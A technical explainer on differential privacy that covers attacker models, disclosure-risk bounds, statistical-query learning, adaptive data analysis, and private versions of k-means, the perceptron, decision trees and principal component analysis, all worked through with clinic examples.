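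In another, harder example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends there. Deleting Bob's account and connections leaves their friendship in the data, though it would not exist without him. Because Bob's participation changed other people's records, differential privacy hides whether the curator used his data but not whether he ever joined. Tschantz and colleagues suggest writing down a causal model of the network and limiting the total effect of Bob's joining, but admit that social processes are hard to model accurately.

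### Attackers who know almost everything

The attacker who knows every other record is still useful for explaining the definition, since the calculations are simple. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who also knows everything about the target except whether the target is in the database.

They prove that a mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy under add-or-remove if and only if its output never multiplies or divides this attacker's odds by more than e^ε. Differential privacy implies this limit by Bayes' rule, as it did for the insurer who knew every other patient's record. The new result is the converse, that a mechanism must be differentially private if it respects the limit for every database, target and prior belief. The same equivalence holds for two other limits. The first keeps the ratio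 of the final belief to the initial one between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The second keeps the difference between the two beliefs to at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), so the largest change allowed at ε = 1 is a rise from about 38% to 62%. This second limit answers critics who objected that differential privacy controls only relative risk, when people care more about absolute risk.

A positive δ weakens these results, because an (ε, δ) guarantee does not mean that ε holds with probability 1 − δ. Kazan and colleagues give an example in which a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee answered "no" to a question about feeling supported, then sees noisy totals released with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. They show that the manager's belief stays between 48% and 52% with probability at least 99%, a bound far below 1 − 10⁻⁷.

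The guarantee is not limited to attackers who know a person's entire record but not whether it is in the database. The equivalence shows that checking a mechanism against such attackers is enough to establish the definition, which then implies the guarantees against other attackers, including Kasiviswanathan and Smith's result for attackers with any beliefs. This matters because hardly any real attacker fits that description, and in a census, where everyone should appear, membership is not a secret at all. Kazan and colleagues chose this attacker because it makes the guarantee easiest to explain, and they do not claim that it is the most realistic one.

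The limits do not always carry over to less informed attackers. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives similar limits for the replace-one relation, again for an attacker who knows all records but one, and states that they "apply to any adversary". That holds if one person's presence tells the attacker nothing about anyone else's. But suppose Ada and Byron always join surveys together. An insurer who knows this, but not whether they joined this one, is comparing datasets that differ in two records, so the release can change the insurer's odds by a factor of e^(2ε).

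Their simulations are more reassuring about δ. For Gaussian noise, the limits failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows.

### Assuming a weaker attacker

A curator could add less noise by assuming that real attackers know less than the definition allows. Kasiviswanathan and Smith analyse one way to do this. Sensitivity covers the worst possible dataset, but most datasets are far from the worst. Suppose a clinic with 1,001 patients publishes its median bill, and bills are capped at $10,000. If the bills are spread evenly, changing one of them moves the median by about $10. If 500 bills are $0 and 501 are $10,000, changing one can move it by the full $10,000. Differential privacy requires enough noise for the second case even if the clinic's bills are spread evenly.

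Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that noise scaled to the $10 still protects people against attackers who consider the extreme datasets very unlikely. Keeping the chance that this protection fails below 1% requires that the attacker give those datasets a probability of less than about one in 160 million. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who has heard that the clinic treats half its patients free and charges the others the maximum.

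A more general approach uses the data itself as the source of randomness. Breutigam and Reischuk (2025), in *Statistical Privacy*, assume that the attacker knows the distribution the records come from but not the records themselves. They argue that the worst case in differential privacy rarely occurs in practice, and that protecting against it often reduces accuracy too much. Earlier versions of the idea include noiseless privacy and distributional differential privacy.

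Suppose each of the clinic's 1,000 patients has an 8% chance of being a carrier, independently of the others. The true count then has a standard deviation of about 8.6, six times that of Laplace noise at ε = 1. An insurer who knows only the 8% rate is so uncertain about the other patients that even the exact count would reveal little about Novak.

The protection shrinks as the insurer learns more. If the insurer knows 900 of the other records, the standard deviation of the unknown part of the count is about 2.7, and if it knows all of them, 0. Breutigam and Reischuk can include known records in their analysis, but the curator has to guess how many there are and cannot withdraw the published count if the insurer learns more next year. They also assume that records are independent, though they note that a database might contain twins. Their definition needs this assumption, unlike that of differential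 privacy. If members of a family share a condition, their records change the count together, so the exact count reveals more about each of them than the formulas allow.

Repeated questions are a more serious problem. Breutigam and Reischuk analyse single queries and leave sequences to later research. The subtraction that exposed Novak requires only two exact answers and no knowledge of anyone's record. Each answer looks safe alone because the insurer cannot predict it, but together they reveal whether Novak is a carrier.

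## How does a statistical-query algorithm become a private one?

An algorithm can often learn a rule from data, such as which symptom predicts a disease, using only averages over many patients. A curator can make such an algorithm private without redesigning it, by adding noise to each average before the algorithm receives it. The statistical-query model describes algorithms that can learn from these noisy averages.

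### Learning from averages alone

The model dates from 1993, and Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, gives the full account. In ordinary machine learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples drawn at random from some population, such as patients' symptoms along with their diagnoses. In the statistical-query model it never sees an example. It submits a function q that gives every possible example a value between 0 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. It gets back some number v with

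|v − E[q(x)]| ≤ τ,

where E[q(x)] is the average of q over the whole population. (Kearns allowed only the values 0 and 1, but the theory is the same for values in between.) The algorithm must succeed whichever number in that range it receives, even if an adversary picks the number.

Suppose a clinic wants to know which of 100 symptoms best predicts a diagnosis. For each symptom, the algorithm queries how often the symptom and the diagnosis disagree. With τ = 0.05, it receives 100 error rates, each within 5 percentage points of the truth, and picks the symptom with the lowest. That symptom's true error rate is at most 10 points above the best one's, because its reported rate may be 5 points too low and the best symptom's 5 points too high.

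Most common learning methods have a version that works this way. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) lists gradient descent, support vector machines, k-means, principal component analysis and neural-network algorithms among them. The few known exceptions include variants of Gaussian elimination and hashing.

### Built for noisy labels

Kearns designed the statistical-query model to find algorithms that still work when some labels are wrong. In the standard version of that problem, each label is wrong independently with some probability η below 1/2.

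Many algorithms fail under such noise because one example can change their conclusions. Suppose patients have a disease exactly when they show all the symptoms in some unknown set. A simple way to find the set is to start with every symptom and strike out any that some ill patient lacks. If a clerk records one healthy patient as ill, the method may strike out a symptom that belongs in the set. A statistical-query version uses a query to estimate, for each symptom, the fraction of patients who are ill and lack it, and strikes the symptom out only if the estimate is clearly above zero.

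Averages also make it possible to undo the noise. If a symptom truly disagrees with the diagnosis at a rate e, then with flipped labels it appears to disagree at the rate

e′ = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e), and therefore e = (e′ − η)/(1 − 2η).

For η = 1/3 this gives e = 3e′ − 1, the same formula that recovers the true rate from Warner's survey. For a general query, the label may affect q for only some examples, so Kearns estimates the two groups separately and corrects only the estimate for the affected group. The correction multiplies any error in e′ by 1/(1 − 2η), so the sample must grow by the square of that factor, or ninefold at η = 1/3. Any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can therefore also be learned efficiently from noisy labels, at any noise rate below 1/2.

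The same two features help protect privacy. Changing one record moves an average over n records by at most 1/n, and the tolerance leaves room for noise. With 10,000 records, one patient can move an average by at most 0.0001, and the clinic's algorithm tolerates errors 500 times as large. The method that rules out a symptom because of a single patient has neither feature, and its output can reveal that such a patient exists.

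### The noisy sums of 2005

Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, turned this observation into a general method, a year before the definition of differential privacy appeared. The curator accepts any function g with values between 0 and 1, and returns

g(d₁) + … + g(dₙ) + noise,

where d₁ to dₙ are the rows of the database and the noise comes from a normal distribution with variance R. After T queries the curator stops answering. Previously, researchers had to prove privacy from scratch for each new algorithm. An algorithm that uses only these noisy sums needs no new proof.

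Their definition of privacy keeps the attacker of Dwork and Nissim's 2004 paper, who knows every row except one person's. Take any yes-or-no fact about that person. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker assigns to it beforehand and p_T the probability after T answers. The definition requires

Pr[ln(p_T/(1 − p_T)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > ε] ≤ δ,

so the attacker's log-odds may rise by more than ε only with probability δ. Because the condition covers every fact and also its opposite, it limits falls in the same way. The attacker's prior beliefs about different people have to be independent, so that learning the other rows does not itself change the starting belief.

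The 2005 condition is very close to the present definition. If an attacker is undecided between two possible records for Novak, the log-odds between them change by exactly the privacy loss. For δ = 0, the 2005 condition is therefore the same as pure differential privacy under the replace-one relation, and for positive δ it implies the (ε, δ) inequality. The later definition no longer requires independence.

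Blum and colleagues proved that normal noise is sufficient if

R > 8T·ln²(T/δ)/ε².

The standard deviation grows roughly as √T, as in the 2004 result. Their proof is a forerunner of advanced composition. It treats the attacker's log-odds as a random walk with one step per answer, and shows that T steps rarely move them by as much as ε. For 100 queries at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 520 on each sum, whereas the exact condition now known for Gaussian noise gives 42. They also analysed Laplace noise of scale T/ε.

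They then observed that noisy sums can answer statistical queries. Their formula for the number of records is unsuitable today because it bounds the variance of the noise by τ, but the statistical-query model requires the error itself to stay within τ. The formula also omits sampling error.

### How many records the conversion needs

A modern derivation starts with a curator who holds n records drawn independently from the population. An algorithm submits k queries with tolerance τ, and we assume for now that it chooses them all in advance. The curator answers each query with its average over the n records plus noise. Each answer therefore has two sources of error, sampling and the added noise, and keeping each within τ/2 keeps the total within τ. Let γ be the acceptable probability that any of the k answers is off by more than τ, with γ/2 allotted to each source of error.

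Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values, limits the probability that one sample average is off by more than τ/2 to 2e^(−nτ²/2). Over k queries the probabilities add up to at most γ/2 if

n ≥ (2/τ²)·ln(4k/γ).

For Laplace noise, basic composition gives each query a share ε/k of the budget. An average has sensitivity 1/n under replace-one, so the noise has scale k/(εn) and exceeds τ/2 with probability e^(−τεn/(2k)). Over k queries this stays within γ/2 if

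n ≥ (2k/(ετ))·ln(2k/γ).

For Gaussian noise, let c be the standard deviation that protects a single count at the chosen ε and δ, which is 4.22 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. For k averages, the noise on each has standard deviation c√k/n. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability γ/(2k). The condition is then

n ≥ 2zc√k/τ.

The clinic's search for the best symptom has k = 100 and τ = 0.05. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.05, z is 3.66. The curator needs enough records to meet both conditions, so n must be at least the larger of the two requirements. Dividing τ equally between the two errors is simple but requires more records than necessary. The last column gives the smallest n under the best division of τ.

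| Noise | Records to control sampling error | Records to control noise | Records needed, τ divided equally | Records needed, best division of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,660 | 0 | – | 1,660 |
| Laplace | 7,190 | 33,200 | 33,200 | 23,000 |
| Gaussian | 7,190 | 6,200 | 7,190 | 6,500 |

Without privacy, sampling error can use up the whole tolerance, so 1,660 records are enough. Privacy therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 4 with Gaussian noise and about 14 with Laplace noise. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues estimate that the 2005 method needs about √k/ε times as much data as an ordinary learner, which would be a factor of 10 here.

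Privacy requires proportionally fewer extra records as the algorithm requires more precision, because the records needed for sampling grow as 1/τ² and those needed for noise only as 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, the clinic would need about 41,500 records without privacy and 72,600 with Gaussian noise, less than twice as many.

The conversion is general, but it does not always need the fewest records. The clinic only needs to know which symptom is best, so it could run the exponential mechanism once at ε = 1 and release nothing else. About 2,100 records would be enough to choose a symptom within 10 points of the best. An algorithm that needs the averages themselves, for example to compute its next step, cannot do this.

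The final rule is as private as the answers, by post-processing. This holds even in the 5% of runs in which an answer may miss its tolerance. It also holds if the records are not a random sample, although the rule may then be useless.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The figure of 1,660 records assumes that the algorithm fixes its 100 questions before seeing any answers. Many algorithms choose each question based on the previous answers, and exact averages can then mislead them badly.

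Suppose the diagnoses and 99 symptoms of the clinic's 1,660 patients are all independent coin flips. An analyst asks for the exact rate at which each symptom agrees with the diagnosis. By chance, some symptoms agree slightly more than half of the time and others slightly less. The analyst then predicts the diagnosis by a majority vote of the symptoms, reversing the votes of those that agreed less than half of the time. The hundredth question is how often this rule is right. The answer will be about 58% on these patients, but the rule is right only 50% of the time on new ones. This error of about 8 points exceeds the tolerance of 5 points, although 1,660 records were enough for any 100 questions fixed in advance.

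This is overfitting, in which a rule picks up accidents of one sample. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule it out, because the last question depends on the same patients who supply its answer. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, note that exact averages are reliable for k adaptive queries only if n is at least of order k/τ², whereas fixed queries need only order ln(k)/τ². Two rounds of questions are enough to cause this overfitting, as in the example. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the error of exact averages is of order √(k/n) at worst, however many rounds there are.

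In the two older remedies, the curator either uses a fresh batch of records for each question or, as Kearns did, uses one sample large enough for every question the algorithm might ask. Fresh batches here take 100 batches of 1,660, or 166,000 records. A single sample of about 14,500 records would cover all 2⁹⁹ voting rules the analyst could have ended up with. But the single sample works only if somebody can list the possible questions in advance, and an analyst who chooses questions after reading earlier answers may ask almost anything.

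### Why private answers limit overfitting

Noise can help because it hides the chance patterns that overfitting depends on. If the clinic answers the same 100 questions with Gaussian noise at a total ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁶, the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The chance agreement of a symptom with the diagnosis has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, so the analyst often reverses the wrong votes. The rule's expected advantage on the 1,660 patients falls from about 8 points to about 3. But the last answer is also noisy, so the analyst needs more records to learn anything precise.

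Differential privacy limits overfitting for every way of choosing the questions. Bassily and colleagues give a short proof for one query. Suppose an (ε, δ)-private procedure reads a sample x₁, …, xₙ and then chooses a query q, with values between 0 and 1. Let x′ be another person from the same population, who is not in the sample. If x′ takes the place of xᵢ, the new sample is a neighbour of the old one, so the procedure chooses its query with almost the same probabilities. But xᵢ is now the outsider, in exactly the position that x′ was in before. It follows that

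E[q(xᵢ)] ≤ e^ε·E[q(x′)] + δ.

The left side, averaged over all i, is the expected value of the query on the sample, and E[q(x′)] on the right is its expected value on the population. Since q never exceeds 1, the sample average exceeds the population average by at most e^ε − 1 + δ in expectation. A similar argument gives the same limit in the other direction.

The limit is about 5 percentage points at ε = 0.05 and 10.5 points at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it is 172 points, which rules out nothing, so this proof does not explain the improvement in the clinic's example. Guaranteeing an accuracy of τ in this way requires ε to be about as small as τ.

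The inequality covers only the average behaviour of one query. To cover all k answers with high probability, Bassily and colleagues imagine running the whole interaction on many independent samples. A monitor who knows the true population averages then picks the worst answer from all the runs. Because the monitor processes only private outputs, its choice is also private by post-processing, and a similar inequality limits how far that answer can be from the truth. If bad answers were at all common in single runs, the monitor would almost always find one, contradicting the limit.

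This leads to what they call a transfer theorem. If a mechanism's answers are within τ of the sample averages, and the mechanism is private with ε = τ and a small enough δ, its answers are also within a constant multiple of τ of the population averages. Gaussian noise at ε = τ has size about √k/(τn), ignoring logarithms. Keeping this below τ requires n of order √k/τ², instead of the k/τ² needed for exact averages. Dwork and five co-authors had proved the first such result earlier in 2015, with a larger power of 1/τ.

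The constants matter when there are few queries. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, keeping the noise on 100 answers within 2.5 points takes about 101,000 records, and under the inequality there can still be another 5 points of error from overfitting. Fresh batches take 166,000 records but keep the total error within 5 points, so privacy has no clear advantage. For 10,000 queries, however, fresh batches take about 26 million records, while keeping the noise within 2.5 points takes only 1.3 million.

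### How many adaptive questions a dataset can answer

For a fixed accuracy, the number of adaptive queries the transfer theorem allows grows roughly as n². In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) report that no computationally efficient mechanism can answer many more, and they examine whether the random noise is needed.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can provably force every deterministic mechanism into a large error after about n queries, up to logarithmic factors, so randomness is necessary against such an attacker. In the simplest case, the mechanism looks only at the values of each query on its own sample. The attacker lists every sample the mechanism might hold and works out how it would answer from each. The attacker then picks a query whose answer, whatever it is, rules out a constant fraction of the list. Such a query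 always exists, and repeating this step soon leaves only the true sample. The attacker can then ask a query that is true of the people in that sample and nobody else. Random noise defeats this attack because the attacker can no longer predict the answer each sample would produce.

A mechanism with b random bits fails after about n + b queries, so answering n² queries takes on the order of n² random bits. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic mechanism can do as well as a random one by extracting a few random bits from the sample and stretching them with a cryptographic generator. Cohen and colleagues first proved the n + b limit only in special cases, then used ChatGPT to find the general proof.

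If the set of possible records is limited, a mechanism with unlimited computing time can answer far more than n² queries. The sample size it needs grows as the logarithm of k, multiplied by √(ln|X|)/τ³, where |X| is the number of possible records. But its running time grows with |X|, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for records of 100 yes-or-no symptoms. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, proved that this sample size is nearly the smallest possible for mechanisms whose answers are also close to the sample averages. For mechanisms that need to be accurate only about the population, the known upper and lower bounds on sample size still differ by a factor of about 1/τ.

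A similar gap remains when the number of possible records is unlimited. The best known mechanisms need about √k/τ² records, and the best known lower bound that applies to all mechanisms is about √k/τ + 1/τ². For 10,000 queries at τ = 0.05, these formulas give 40,000 and 2,400 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) poses as an open question whether any mechanism can match the lower bound.

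All of these results about overfitting assume that the records are independent draws from the population. The proof for one query needs this assumption to swap xᵢ with the outsider, because a relative of someone in the sample is not interchangeable with a stranger. If Ada's and Byron's records are both in the data, the privacy guarantee for each record still holds, but the guarantee that the answers generalise may not. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers understand much less about adaptive questions when records are correlated.

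## How are k-means, the perceptron, decision trees and principal components made private?

Textbooks usually describe learning algorithms as handling one record at a time, and adding noise to averages cannot protect such a procedure. In 2005 Blum and colleagues rewrote k-means, the perceptron, the decision-tree learner ID3 and principal component analysis to avoid this problem. In each algorithm, they replaced the step that uses individual records with noisy sums, and everything after that step is post-processing.

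### k-means

The k-means algorithm divides points into k clusters. It starts with k guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.

Publishing which cluster a person belongs to could expose that person, so the private version of k-means keeps the assignments secret. It can do this because the next round needs only the new centres, and each centre is a sum divided by a count. In each round, the algorithm queries the number of points in each cluster and the sum of their values in each coordinate, which makes k + kd queries for k clusters in d dimensions. Each query is an ordinary sum over people, because a point's nearest centre depends only on that point and on the centres released in the previous round.

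Suppose a curator runs ten rounds of k-means with five clusters on 100,000 points in the unit square, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for the whole run. In each round, one person changes one count by 1 and two coordinate sums by at most 1 each, however many clusters there are. The Euclidean length of these changes is at most √3 for one round and √30 for all ten. At this ε and δ, a single count would need Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.22, so every count and sum here needs 4.22 × √30, or about 23. The table shows two of the clusters in one round, with noise of +23 on the count, −23 on the first coordinate sum and +23 on the second.

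| | Large cluster | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| True count | 30,000 | 60 |
| True coordinate sums | 9,000 and 18,000 | 54 and 6 |
| True centre | (0.300, 0.600) | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Noisy count | 30,023 | 83 |
| Noisy coordinate sums | 8,977 and 18,023 | 31 and 29 |
| Noisy centre | (0.299, 0.600) | (0.37, 0.35) |

The large cluster's centre hardly moves, while the small cluster's centre jumps from a corner to near the middle of the square. If the noise had the opposite sign, that centre would land at (2.08, −0.46), outside the square. In the next round, the misplaced centre collects points from other clusters, and the small cluster's own points may join a neighbouring cluster. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a mechanism that reliably located a cluster of one person would reveal that person's record.

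The output is useful when the number of points in each cluster is much larger than the standard deviation of the noise. In this example, a cluster needs about 2,600 points for an error of about 0.01 in each coordinate. Measuring coordinates from the middle of the square, so that they run from −1/2 to 1/2, would cut the standard deviation from 23 to 16 without weakening the privacy guarantee. The 2005 formula would require a standard deviation of about 650, partly because it counts all 15 queries in a round although each person affects only three.

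Ordinary k-means can run until the centres stop moving, but the curator of a private version has to fix the number of rounds in advance to know how much noise to add. Su, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private k-Means Clustering*, use five rounds, which work well in many settings but are too few when there are many clusters. *FastLloyd* (2024) uses two to seven. The starting centres also affect the result, but choosing them from the data would use up some of the privacy budget. Su and colleagues place them at random but well apart, while *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) takes them from public data. It then runs three rounds and gives 75% of each round's budget to the sums and 25% to the counts.

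### Clustering a noisy grid

Su and colleagues also tried dividing the space into equal cells, publishing a noisy count for each, and clustering the cells. Anyone can run k-means on the published counts repeatedly, from different starting points, without further privacy loss, because this is post-processing. For 100,000 points in the plane at ε = 1, their rule for choosing the number of cells gives 10,000, with an average of ten points each, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4.

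They compared the methods on six datasets at values of ε from 0.05 to 2. The grid was clearly better at small ε on the four datasets with two or three dimensions, and noisy k-means was better at almost every ε on the two with six and ten. Their error analysis explains why. Doubling the number of records cuts the squared error of a noisy k-means centre by three quarters in any dimension. With the grid, it cuts the error by half in two dimensions but only by about a fifth in ten, because the cells must be large to hold enough points.

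Their best method uses half the budget on a grid and the other half on a single round of noisy k-means starting from the grid's centres. They measured quality by the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre, after scaling every coordinate to between −1 and 1. On 107,091 locations from the social network Gowalla at ε = 0.7, this distance was 0.02172 for the combined method and 0.02174 for the grid alone, both close to ordinary k-means. The extra round helped more on Adult, a dataset of 48,841 people with six numerical attributes, where it reduced the distance from 0.370 to 0.244 at ε = 0.05.

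### Smooth sensitivity

The 2005 paper did not prove that its private k-means ends near the best centres. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2007) point this out in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* and give a method with such a proof, using a new way of setting the noise.

The local sensitivity of a calculation is the most its result can move when one record changes in the dataset the curator actually has. In the earlier example of a clinic's median bill, the local sensitivity is about $10 if the bills are evenly spread, although the ordinary sensitivity is $10,000.

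Scaling the noise to local sensitivity is not private, because the amount of noise can reveal information about the data. Suppose a clinic publishes the median of 1,001 bills, of which 502 are $0 and 499 are $10,000. No single change can move the median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the clinic publishes exactly $0. If one of the $0 bills becomes $10,000, the median is still $0, but one more change could raise it to $10,000, so the clinic adds a lot of noise. Anyone who sees a published value other than $0 can therefore rule out the first dataset.

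The remedy is to use a quantity that changes only slightly from one dataset to its neighbour. The smooth sensitivity of f on a dataset D is

S(D) = max LS(D′) · e^(−β·dist(D, D′)) over all datasets D′,

where LS is the local sensitivity, dist is the number of records in which the two datasets differ, and β sets how quickly distant datasets stop mattering. Neighbouring datasets have values of S within a factor of e^β of each other, and no smaller function with this property is always at least as large as the local sensitivity.

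For the evenly spread bills, changing j records can raise the local sensitivity to about $10 × (j + 1), so S is the largest value of 10(j + 1)e^(−βj) over all j. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, β can be set to 0.034, which makes S about $110. The noise on the median then has a standard deviation of about $310, compared with $14,100 for ordinary Laplace noise at ε = 1. If half the patients pay nothing and the rest pay the maximum, S rises to $10,000, because changing one record can move the median by that much.

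Nissim and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute smooth sensitivity for cluster centres, so they run ordinary k-means on many small random samples of the data and combine the resulting sets of centres. Each person appears in few samples, so one record can affect only a few of the sets. The combining rule tolerates a minority of outlying sets, and its smooth sensitivity is easy to compute. The final centres are provably accurate when the clusters are well separated.

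Su and colleagues tested a simplified version of this approach, from a system called GUPT, which averages the cluster centres found in separate blocks of data. It was by far the worst method they tested. Using much smaller blocks improved it greatly, but it still did worse than noisy k-means. GUPT had come out ahead in an earlier comparison only because that comparison ran noisy k-means for many more rounds than necessary.

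### The perceptron

The perceptron finds a straight boundary between two classes. Each example is a vector x with a label y of +1 or −1, and the aim is a weight vector w for which the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ has the same sign as y for every example. The algorithm picks a misclassified example, adds y·x to w, and repeats until none are left.

The ordinary perceptron exposes people because its final weight vector w is a sum of particular examples. The private version uses all the misclassified examples at once. In each round, it computes a noisy count of them and a noisy sum of their vectors y·x, divides the sum by the count, and adds the result to w. This takes d + 1 queries per round, where d is the number of coordinates in x. The algorithm stops when the noisy count is no longer much larger than the noise.

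The usual proof that the perceptron succeeds still works, because it relies on only two facts about each vector that the algorithm adds: the vector does not already point the same way as w, and it points at least a little way towards a correct boundary. If both facts hold for every misclassified example, they hold for the average too. If a correct boundary exists with a margin of at least m on both sides, and no example is longer than 1, the proof by Blum and colleagues limits the number of rounds to 32/m², although the printed theorem gives 32/m.

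With m = 0.2, that is 800 rounds, compared with 25 without noise. In each round, a person can change the count by 1 and the vector by a distance of 1, so at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the noise must have a standard deviation of 4.22 × √1600, or about 170. The proof also requires the noise in the averaged vector to be shorter than about a quarter of the margin. In ten dimensions, this holds only while at least about 10,700 examples are misclassified. A curator with a million records can therefore expect to reach an error rate of about 1%, but one with 20,000 records gets no useful guarantee. The bound on rounds is pessimistic, and a curator who runs fewer rounds can add less noise.

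### Perturbing the objective

For linear classifiers, a later method adds noise once instead of in every round. Kamalika Chaudhuri, Claire Monteleoni and Anand Sarwate developed it for logistic regression and support vector machines, which choose w by minimising an average loss over the examples. Unlike the perceptron, these methods do not need the classes to be perfectly separable. The curator draws a random vector b and minimises

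(1/n)·Σ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)·‖w‖² + (1/n)·⟨b, w⟩,

then publishes the w at the minimum. The middle term, which penalises large weights, is common in ordinary machine learning. The last one tilts the whole function slightly in a random direction.

The privacy proof starts from the published w. The slope of the function is zero at its minimum, so for any dataset only one value of b could have produced that w. If each example's loss has a slope of at most 1, replacing one record changes this b by at most 2. The curator draws b with probability density proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), so the density changes by a factor of at most e^(ε′). ε′ is slightly smaller than ε to cover a correction that vanishes as n and λ grow.

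With ten features and 10,000 records at ε = 1, the random vector b has an average length of about 20, so the tilt adds a slope of about 0.002 to the average loss, whose own slope can be as large as 1. The method needs a loss with a single minimum, which rules out neural networks and principal components. Its privacy guarantee also holds only for the exact minimum, but real software stops when it gets close enough.

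### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a patient through a series of questions, such as whether the patient has a fever. The ID3 algorithm builds one from the top down. It picks the attribute that best separates the labels, splits the records by that attribute, and repeats on each branch. A branch ends in a leaf when all its records have the same label or no attributes remain, and the leaf predicts the most common label among them.

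Left to run, ID3 keeps splitting until some leaves contain one or two people, and such a leaf discloses their labels. The scores used to choose attributes, however, need only counts. For attribute A, let N_j be the number of records in the branch with value j, and N_jk the number that also have label k. ID3 picks the attribute with the highest value of

V = Σ N_jk · log(N_jk / N_j), summed over all j and k.

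V is 0 if the attribute separates the labels perfectly and negative otherwise. Blum and colleagues compute it from noisy counts. They leave out terms whose noisy counts are small, because the ratio of two small noisy counts is unreliable and the logarithm is undefined if a count is negative. They also turn a branch into a leaf once its noisy size falls below a threshold proportional to the noise. With these rules, the chosen attribute is very likely to be nearly as good as the best one.

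The weakness of this recipe is that it scores every attribute separately. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients and 20 yes-or-no symptoms, and wants a tree that asks five questions before each prediction. At each level, a patient is in only one branch but affects one count there for each of the 20 symptoms. With one more count in a leaf, each patient affects 101 counts, so Laplace noise at ε = 1 needs a standard deviation of about 143. By the fifth question, an average branch holds 625 patients, or about 156 for each combination of one symptom and the diagnosis, so the noise is almost as large as the counts.

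*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes the improvement that Arik Friedman and Assaf Schuster made in 2010, which is to choose the attribute directly with the exponential mechanism. The clinic then needs only one release per level, however many attributes there are. If the score is the number of patients the split would classify correctly, each of the five choices and the leaf counts can have a budget of ε = 1/6. At least 95% of the time, the chosen symptom then classifies at most 72 fewer patients correctly than the best one. That error is tolerable in a branch of 625 patients but not in much smaller branches, so private trees have to stay shallow. The clinic can also prune the finished tree by its noisy counts without using any more of the budget.

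Forests, which combine many trees, face a similar choice in dividing the budget. If T trees all use the same records, basic composition gives each one ε/T. If each tree has its own separate share of the records, each can use the full ε, but it learns from fewer people. A tree can also pick its questions at random without looking at the data, which leaves its whole budget for the leaves. With 32 leaves at ε = 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4, and an average leaf holds about 312 patients. But random questions are less informative, so a forest usually needs many such trees. Boosting is harder to make private, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and their privacy losses add up.

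Reyzin notes that no algorithm that relies on statistical queries, as this approach does, can efficiently learn all decision trees, even with no privacy requirement. ID3 works when single attributes carry some information about the label, which is often true in practice.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the few directions along which the records vary most, so that an analyst can describe each person with, say, four numbers instead of a hundred. It computes a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all people, of attribute i times attribute j. The principal components are the top eigenvectors of this matrix. (Usually the analyst first subtracts the average of each attribute, which needs d more queries.)

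Principal component analysis uses the data only to compute a d × d matrix, and each entry of that matrix is a sum, so the 2005 method adds noise to all d² entries and computes the eigenvectors of the result. Chaudhuri, Sarwate and Sinha (2012), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Differentially-Private Principal Components*, pointed out that independent noise on every entry makes the symmetric matrix asymmetric, so its eigenvectors may contain complex numbers. They fixed this by using the same noise for entries (i, j) and (j, i).

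Much of the progress since 2005 has come from working out how little noise the matrix needs. If every record has length at most 1, one person changes the whole matrix by a straight-line distance of at most 1, regardless of the number of attributes d. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, noise with a standard deviation of 4.22 on each entry is therefore enough. For 100 attributes, the 2005 formula gives about 6,500, and the formula of Chaudhuri and colleagues gives about 660. *Analyze Gauss* (Dwork, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) showed that well-tuned noise on the matrix gives nearly the best possible accuracy.

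For the result to be useful, the eigengap, which is the difference between the last eigenvalue the analyst keeps and the first one left out, must be large enough. *Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum at about √d/ε, ignoring logarithms. Below that, the noise can replace important directions with unimportant ones. For 10,000 people, 100 attributes and an eigengap of 500, the error in the first component is about 42/500, or roughly 5 degrees. With the noise in the 2005 formula, the clinic would need about 15 million people for the same accuracy.

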